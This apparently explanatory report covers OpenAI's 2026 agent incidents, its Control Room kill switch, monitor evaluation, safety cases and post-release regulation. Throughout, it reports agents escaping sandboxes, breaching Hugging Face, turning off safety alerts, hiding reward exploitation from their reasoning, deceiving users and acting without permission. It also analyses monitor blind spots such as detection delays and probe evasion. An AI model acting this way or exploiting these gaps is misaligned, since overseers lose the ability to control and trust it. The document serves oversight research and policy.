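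The breach reached human review in eighteen minutes, a huge improvement on July. But the monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't hold each action for approval, so it detected the breach only after it had happened. In this case the model contacted a chatbot, which did little damage. If it had sent out a secret in the first minute, the review would have been useful mainly for finding out what had leaked.

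### Control Room

A responder who decides to stop an agent also needs a reliable way to do it. OpenAI's research jobs run on many different programs that change often, and a stop button built into each program might fail or be missing. On 9 November the company announced Control Room, a central service that cuts off the model's output instead. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains the procedure:

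1. A researcher starts a job, which must have an approved safety case if it involves agents, and the job receives an identification number from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitor has told Control Room to stop the job, the engine refuses the request.

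The program that started the job may keep running, but without further output from the model it has no new actions to carry out. The engines store recent permissions for a short time so they don't have to check every request with Control Room. As a result, a stopped job can continue for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI wants to reduce this to zero.

If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse all requests. This meets one of Ferrando's conditions for a gate, that the action must also stop if the gate fails. Another condition is that everything passes through the gate, so OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (2026), refusal on failure already applied to frontier research in November and was due to cover the rest within days.

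Control Room can't undo what the agent has already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* (2026) stresses that the 35 seconds start only when a person or program decides to intervene. The earlier stages take much longer. Suppose OpenAI has reached its goal of a check every 30 minutes, and an agent breaks out of its sandbox just after one. The next check may be half an hour away, the alert may take 15 minutes to reach a person, and that person has 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. With the final 35 seconds, stopping the agent could take about an hour and a quarter. That would be soon enough to stop an attack that takes days to prepare, but too late to stop an unauthorised payment.

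OpenAI has published neither independent tests of Control Room nor figures for how often it has stopped a job, or stopped one by mistake.

### What the replay of July can show

OpenAI tested the rebuilt monitor on the recorded events of July. In that test, the monitor alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The company believes that responders would have had time to stop the agents.

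This is good evidence about the July incident. It confirms that the records contained enough to raise an alarm early, and that the agents' conduct was recognisable without knowing the outcome. It is much weaker evidence about future incidents, partly because OpenAI already knew what to look for. During its investigation, the company had used hindsight to make its monitor better at recognising the types of behaviour that occurred in July, so the monitor's success with those types is weak evidence that it would recognise new ones.

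One success is also weak evidence that the monitor is reliable. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, it is compatible with a monitor that catches only 5 per cent of incidents. By the 3/n rule, OpenAI would need about 60 catches in a row to show that the monitor misses no more than 5 per cent, and those incidents would have to resemble future ones. Even 60 catches might not show that the monitor would catch an agent that hides its plans, or one that attacks in an hour instead of several days.

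Like the road users in a replayed driving scene, the recorded agents can't react. The July agents were working in an evaluation without behavioural monitoring, and they might have written less in their reasoning if they had learned about a monitor. In OpenAI's earlier test, the long-running model ran again and could respond to the new safeguards, but OpenAI noted that it wouldn't necessarily attempt the same misconduct a second time. A session without an alert might therefore mean either that the monitor had missed misconduct or that there was none.

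A replay of one bad week also doesn't show how many false alarms the same settings would have raised in ordinary weeks. There might have been dozens, and staff who had dismissed those might have dismissed this alert too. The replay measures when the alert would have arrived, but OpenAI is still assuming that people would have acted on it in time.

The September case is better evidence, although it is also only one case. The monitor was working live on events that nobody had selected for the test, and a person responded. The behaviour was not entirely new, since the July incident also involved reaching the internet from an isolated environment. OpenAI knows about the September case because the monitor caught it. Any breaches the monitor missed would remain unknown unless somebody found them by other means, as Hugging Face did in July.

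Besides the replay, OpenAI tests its monitors on simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Simulated attacks can cover cases that have never occurred, but only those that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes monitoring, fixed tests and adversarial audits as three sources of evidence, each with its own weaknesses.

### Whether fixing incidents fixes the cause

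Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* (2026), approved of OpenAI's decision to pause the long-running model and of its openness about it. He also welcomed the new safeguards as an additional line of defence. But he objects that developers now expect their models to be misaligned and respond only when the misalignment interferes with a planned deployment. In his view, each repair then addresses the latest incident but not its cause, so the problem reappears in a form the repair doesn't cover.

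The sequence of events gives this objection some support. In all three episodes, a model bypassed a restriction when it could have stopped. OpenAI fixed the first problem, but models were already showing a similar tendency in evaluations that the fix did not cover. In September a model again escaped an isolated environment, though this counts against the intervening fixes only to the extent that the model had received the new training. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened one of its internal monitoring systems during coding work, and that the company had no satisfying explanation, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, had acknowledged to the journalist Alex Heath in August that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" (quoted by Mowshowitz).

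OpenAI argues for learning from limited deployment because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. If only a few people use a new model, under supervision, its failures should be small and the developer can turn them into better tests. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on tests derived from real incidents also made it behave more safely in use. This is some evidence that the lessons carry over to new situations, although the company gives no figures.

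Some of the changes also go beyond fixing individual failures. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and training for this kept a model within its instructions for longer. It is expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for recognising that a task is broken or impossible and stopping. Other training teaches agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. In July, one agent had hesitated over whether an attack was permitted, then accepted a go-ahead that another agent posted as authorisation.

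These measures address only the causes that OpenAI could identify after each incident. The training itself may be a deeper cause. When OpenAI reviewed a run that had contributed to IM1, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on, and that the training had reinforced them. If rewarding models for finishing tasks keeps teaching them to treat restrictions as obstacles, restrictions and monitors will have to be updated repeatedly as the models learn new behaviors.

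Monitoring is still useful despite Mowshowitz's objection, and he doesn't claim otherwise. It helps OpenAI understand the cause he wants the company to remove. The weaker part of OpenAI's case is the assumption that failures will stay small while the company learns from them. The July evaluations took place before any release, and the damage still reached other companies. The Indian Express reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

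### If the reasoning becomes harder to read

Much of this monitoring depends on models writing down what they are doing, and a developer could easily train them to stop without meaning to. Suppose a model cheats on a task and says so in its reasoning, and the developer lowers the reward when a monitor notices. The model can avoid the penalty next time by not cheating or by not mentioning it. Training favours whichever change gets more reward, and a model that cheats silently still gets the reward from cheating. OpenAI has observed this in its own experiments, where agents went on exploiting the reward but kept their reasoning from revealing it.

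OpenAI therefore keeps training samples that a monitor flags and leaves their reward unchanged. This protects the monitor, but if the misconduct earned a reward, the model still receives it and may become more likely to repeat the behaviour. OpenAI has to discourage misconduct by other means, such as separate graders, which also put some pressure on the model to hide it.

The models' reasoning is already becoming harder to read without any deliberate penalty. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that if later generations decline as GPT-6 Astra did, the company would probably soon be much less confident that its current systems could detect many forms of misbehaviour. OpenAI links the problem to models' growing control over what their chains of thought contain, and is investigating whether future training can reverse this.

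Of the four layers, this would weaken Layer 1 the most, because its reviewer often has to rely on the stated reason for an action to tell whether it is innocent or dishonest. That is a problem for OpenAI's frontier training runs and internal coding agents, which don't use the probes and depend on the reviewer as their first check. Layer 3 would be weakened the least, because network logs still record that a model has reached the internet, whatever it writes.

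As an alternative, OpenAI is investigating monitors that read the model's internal activity. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use probes that need little compute, followed by a reviewing model, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, but they use them to catch people misusing a model. Neither company's work addresses the possibility that a model could learn to evade the probes through reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still evaluating whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it keeps sending the random 5 per cent to a reviewer that reads the reasoning.

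## Safety cases and legal duties to keep checking after release

If a model's reasoning becomes harder to read, its developer needs to know which safety claims relied on reading it. A safety case can show this because it sets out how each claim depends on evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: the objectives a system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise.

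The UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Other industries followed after a series of accidents, when critics objected that checking designs against fixed rules didn't make developers think about the safety of the whole system. A developer writing a safety case therefore has to argue that the system is safe enough, and explain why the test results support that conclusion, even if the system passed the best available tests.

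### A safety case for the office agent

The office agent that pays invoices is simple enough to illustrate a complete safety case. The objective is that the company wrongly pays fewer than 2 in every 1,000 invoices the agent handles. The case covers one version of the model, with its current tools and only domestic suppliers. Four claims support the conclusion that the agent meets the objective.

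| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The gate releases a payment only against a recorded, unused approval | A proof about the gate |
| No payment bypasses the gate | A monitoring record: each night a program compares the bank statement with the gate's log, and it has found no mismatch |
| The agent misdescribes fewer than 1 in 1,000 invoices to the manager | A test: 3,000 invoices, none misdescribed |
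| Managers approve fewer than 1 in 100 false invoices that the agent describes accurately | A test: 300 planted false invoices, none approved |

The argument is that a wrong payment can't happen in any other way. Either the money bypassed the gate, or the gate released it without a valid approval, or a manager approved an invoice that the company shouldn't have paid. In the last case the agent had either misdescribed the invoice or described it accurately. If at most 1 in 100 incoming invoices is false, accurately described false invoices that managers approve make up at most 1 in 10,000 of the total. Adding the misdescribed ones gives 1.1 in 1,000, which is within the limit. (Each test bound holds with 95 per cent confidence, so the sum holds with at least 90.)

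The proof assumes that everything passes through the gate. The company can check whether that is still true only from the bank's records, up to a day late. The accuracy of the agent's descriptions depends on the language model, which nobody can prove accurate, so the company has to test it. Writing out the argument also makes the company consider the managers, whom it would have missed if it had tested only its software.

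Buhl and colleagues sketch a much more ambitious case for a frontier model. In it, the yearly probability that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below one in 10 million. By the 3/n rule, establishing this from the record alone would take 30 million years without such an event. The sketch relies instead on an "inability argument", that the model couldn't cause such harm even if it tried. Experts define capabilities that would make the harm possible, and evaluators and outside red teams check whether the model has them.

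AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers such arguments sufficient only while models lack the relevant capabilities. OpenAI can hardly make such an argument about hacking now that its agents have broken into Hugging Face. It has to argue that its safeguards work or that its models won't use their hacking ability, and both are harder to show. Joshua Clymer, an early proponent of safety cases for AI, gives one reason in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*: a problem can be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use. The same discussion warns that setting out to build an argument for safety may encourage motivated reasoning.

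### Tying each claim to an indicator

A static safety case describes the system as it was when the case was written. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes keeping the case up to date by tying its claims to indicators, much as UL 4600 does for driverless cars. If an indicator crossed its threshold, the developer would have to reassess the claim and everything that depends on it.

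An auditor could check 500 of the office agent's descriptions every month and reopen the claim about them after three errors. If the true error rate is 1 in 1,000, the most the claim allows, three or more errors will occur in about 1.4 per cent of months, which means a false alarm about once every six years. If the rate rises to 1 in 100, the check has an 88 per cent chance of detecting the change in the first month. But if the rate only triples, the chance is 19 per cent a month, and the company may exceed its limit for some time before anyone notices. A lower threshold would detect this sooner but cause more false alarms.

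When the alarm goes off, the company can use the safety case to see which work it has to redo. It has to retest the descriptions and recalculate the total, but the proof about the gate is still valid. The alarm shows that the old test no longer supports the claim, though the agent may still be safe.

Claims can depend on each other as well. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

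- Training did not incentivise subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection. If monitors find no attempts in 100,000 sessions and they detect 90 per cent of attempts, the 3/n rule puts the true rate below about 1 in 30,000. If the models' reasoning becomes harder to read and detection falls to 30 per cent, the bound rises to about 1 in 10,000, even though the monitoring record is the same. A measure of how readable the reasoning is should therefore be an indicator for both claims.

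### Events that reopen a case

Some changes undermine the evidence before any indicator moves. A developer can list them in advance.

If the developer retrains the model, the proof about the gate still holds, but the tests of the agent's descriptions were done on the old weights, which the company no longer uses.

If the company gives the agent a new tool for issuing refunds, the theorem about the gate is still true but no longer covers all the money that leaves the account.

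When a foreign branch starts using the software, it brings invoices in another language and managers who were not part of the test with planted invoices. The safety case doesn't cover this use, even though the software hasn't changed.

An agent that learns during deployment which descriptions get quick approval may drift towards flattering ones. This is the hardest change to manage because there is no release date on which to repeat the tests.

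Buhl and colleagues suggest a buffer for unannounced changes. Their sketch allows for a year of expected improvements from better prompting and supporting software, and a limited amount of additional training. Once a model has used up the buffer, the developer must prepare a new safety case. For an agent that learns in use, a similar limit could apply to how much it has stored since the last test, though nobody has a good measure of how much stored experience changes behaviour.

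New knowledge, like a new model, can require a safety argument to be checked again. On 23 October 2026, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. Frontier training had restarted three weeks earlier. Any argument that the system would contain an agent had to be rechecked, even though the system had not changed since the day before.

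### Whether a case written for release comes too late

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that researchers working on safety cases for frontier AI have borrowed the term from safety engineering but left out much of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing the system and maintain it until the system is retired. Most published work on safety cases for frontier AI instead addresses whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and relies mainly on the argument that testers found nothing badly wrong. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, with flight tests as one step among many.

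They want the case to include decisions about training data, the company's organisation, and whether to build a type of model at all. For example, before training a more capable architecture whose reasoning people can't read, a developer could consider its risk. They also criticise one published case for citing evidence that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks without explaining how the evidence supports that claim. Without such explanations, and without real risk management behind them, a safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

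The events of July support the criticism about timing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came mostly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so nobody would have prepared a safety case for its release. The analogy with aircraft is less convincing. Engineers know fairly well how a thicker spar affects a wing's strength, but developers have no comparable theory of how a change in training affects a model's behavior. A careful record of training decisions can help find causes afterwards, but it can't yet replace testing the trained model.

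There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in the industries that invented them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a 2021 study led by Habli, one of the critics. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but this is hard to test because accidents are rare and nobody can run the same power station both with and without one.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

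OpenAI moved partway towards the engineers' position on 28 September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls "an aspirational north star". It doubts that such cases can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

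The guidelines cover three technical areas. For alignment training, developers should repair tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set the levels of recognition that would block further work. For containment, they should have models from the current training run attack the sandbox, and should store transcripts where no person or agent can alter them. For monitoring, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI was still completing this safeguard a month later.

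Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), describes how OpenAI wants people to review the documentation:

1. The training team writes the case.
2. A colleague from outside the team writes a dissent, looking for holes in the case and giving an independent estimate of the risk, and the team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
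4. If a new finding might invalidate the case, a prepared plan to pause every affected run takes effect.

The dissent is a sensible defence against motivated reasoning, though everyone involved in the procedure works for the same company. Auditors are supposed to have enough access to check the case.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment inside or outside the company. The attack on Hugging Face took place during an evaluation, so a safety case confined to training might not have covered it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had gone further, introducing safety cases as a process and requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to the public. During research, OpenAI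 relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring because it isn't yet confident that a model is aligned. As access to the model widens, OpenAI relies more on controls built into the product and on the model's alignment, which is the hardest part of the safety case to support.

OpenAI has withheld a model on such grounds. It dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model deceived users about its actions more often than GPT-6 Astra did, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But OpenAI announced this at about the same time as the guidelines, so the decision is not evidence that the new procedure works.

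Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), welcomes the guidelines but thinks following all of them wouldn't make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the reliance on lists of risks, and he would count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. He has a point about safety cases under the definition Buhl and colleagues use, because the guidelines mostly describe good practices, and a developer could follow them all and still lack an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

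InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that on 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed extending a similar duty to the whole industry. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross an agreed capability threshold, and the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without triggering a review, unless other evaluations detected the change. The proposal does not specify who would enforce it.

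### What the laws require

Existing rules differ most in what sets off a new check.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must follow a written plan and use the data to judge whether the system still complies with the Act. The article sets no fixed interval for these checks. If the system no longer complies, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

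A frontier model is not automatically a high-risk system in this sense, but providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have separate duties. The EU's code of practice sets out one way of meeting them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties are binding, and the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers who sign agree to monitor their models after release and to keep a safety report on each one up to date. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to reconsidering the report for its most capable models at least every six months. It also commits to revising the report if new weights from further training change the model's capabilities, or if a new integration, such as a tool, raises the risk.

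The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, ranging from two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure, to five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, to 15 days for some other harms. The time runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved. OpenAI connected its agents with the July attack nine days after the break-in, and a rule of this kind wouldn't count those nine days. A provider that monitors less learns of fewer incidents and so has fewer to report, which makes the duty to monitor more important than the deadlines.

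Many of these duties begin when a company releases a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with EU and Californian rules, applies its risk process to externally deployed models. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting round oversight. This limited coverage matters because the most serious incidents of 2026 happened inside the laboratory.

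The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed rules for changes to a system after approval. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer of an AI medical device can set out the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and its assessment of the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company whose software detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new scanner, provided the retrained version still detects 95 per cent of the strokes in a reserved set of scans. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

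This is close to a dynamic safety case with legal force, since the regulator and the manufacturer agree beforehand what evidence each kind of change needs. It works because the device performs one task and has a measurable error rate. A frontier developer can't list the uses customers will find for its next model, so it could write such a plan for only a few narrow functions.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, but a company can release several frontier models in a year. Between August 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI moved from GPT-5 through GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, so an annual auditor who examined only the current model would have missed most of them. An annual audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures, such as whether it reopened a safety case each time its own rules required it.

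These rules require tests, documentation, monitoring or audits. They allow a mathematical proof as part of the evidence, but none requires one. For a high-risk system in the EU, a proof couldn't replace the duty to monitor, because Article 72 requires data about how the system performs in use.

### Whether anyone can do the monitoring

The NIST report by Rao and colleagues casts doubt on the laws' assumption that companies know how to monitor AI systems. NIST reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025, attended by staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by type of monitoring and type of difficulty. The report identifies six categories of monitoring, and the examples here add the office agent to them.

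| Category | Example for the office agent |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still describe invoices accurately? |
| Operations | Does the gate respond in time during busy periods? |
| Human factors | Do managers still read what they approve? |
| Security | Can a supplier hide instructions in an invoice? |
| Compliance | Does it handle personal data lawfully? |
| Large-scale impacts | What happens to small suppliers if most companies use such agents? |

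The main obstacle to monitoring functionality is missing ground truth. A monitor can count errors only if somebody knows the right answers, which after release are often late, expensive or unavailable. The auditor who checks 500 descriptions a month has to read 500 invoices. Whether a medical adviser was right may become clear only years later, or never. Participants also lacked the agreed baselines and thresholds that a dynamic safety case compares its indicators with, and some were unsure what to do when they found an anomaly.

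Fragmented logs make compliance harder to check even when the relevant events were recorded. Parts of an AI system often run on different machines and belong to different companies, and communication delays make it impossible to record the state of many agents at the same instant. If a rule requires approval before payment, a monitor has to know which came first, but it may put the two in the wrong order if their log entries come from servers whose clocks differ by a few seconds.

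Much of this information also never reaches the people who could use it. A model's developer often doesn't know how customers use it, and customers can't see how the developer trained it. Privacy law and contracts may forbid sharing logs. Participants complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Papers in the review add that no central body receives such reports and that each public database uses its own criteria. When one company finds a flaw, another company that relies on the same model may therefore not update its safety case.

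Rao and colleagues list deception as the one obstacle specific to security monitoring. Participants asked how anyone would detect a model that was trying to undermine its own monitors, and the report gives no method for doing so. It lists the problems experts considered unsolved but does not measure how common or serious they are. The workshops also took place more than a year before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since shown that a well-resourced developer can overcome some of these difficulties using logs inside its own systems. A company that rents a model and has only its own records is in a much weaker position, and Article 72 will apply to many such companies if they offer high-risk systems under their own names.
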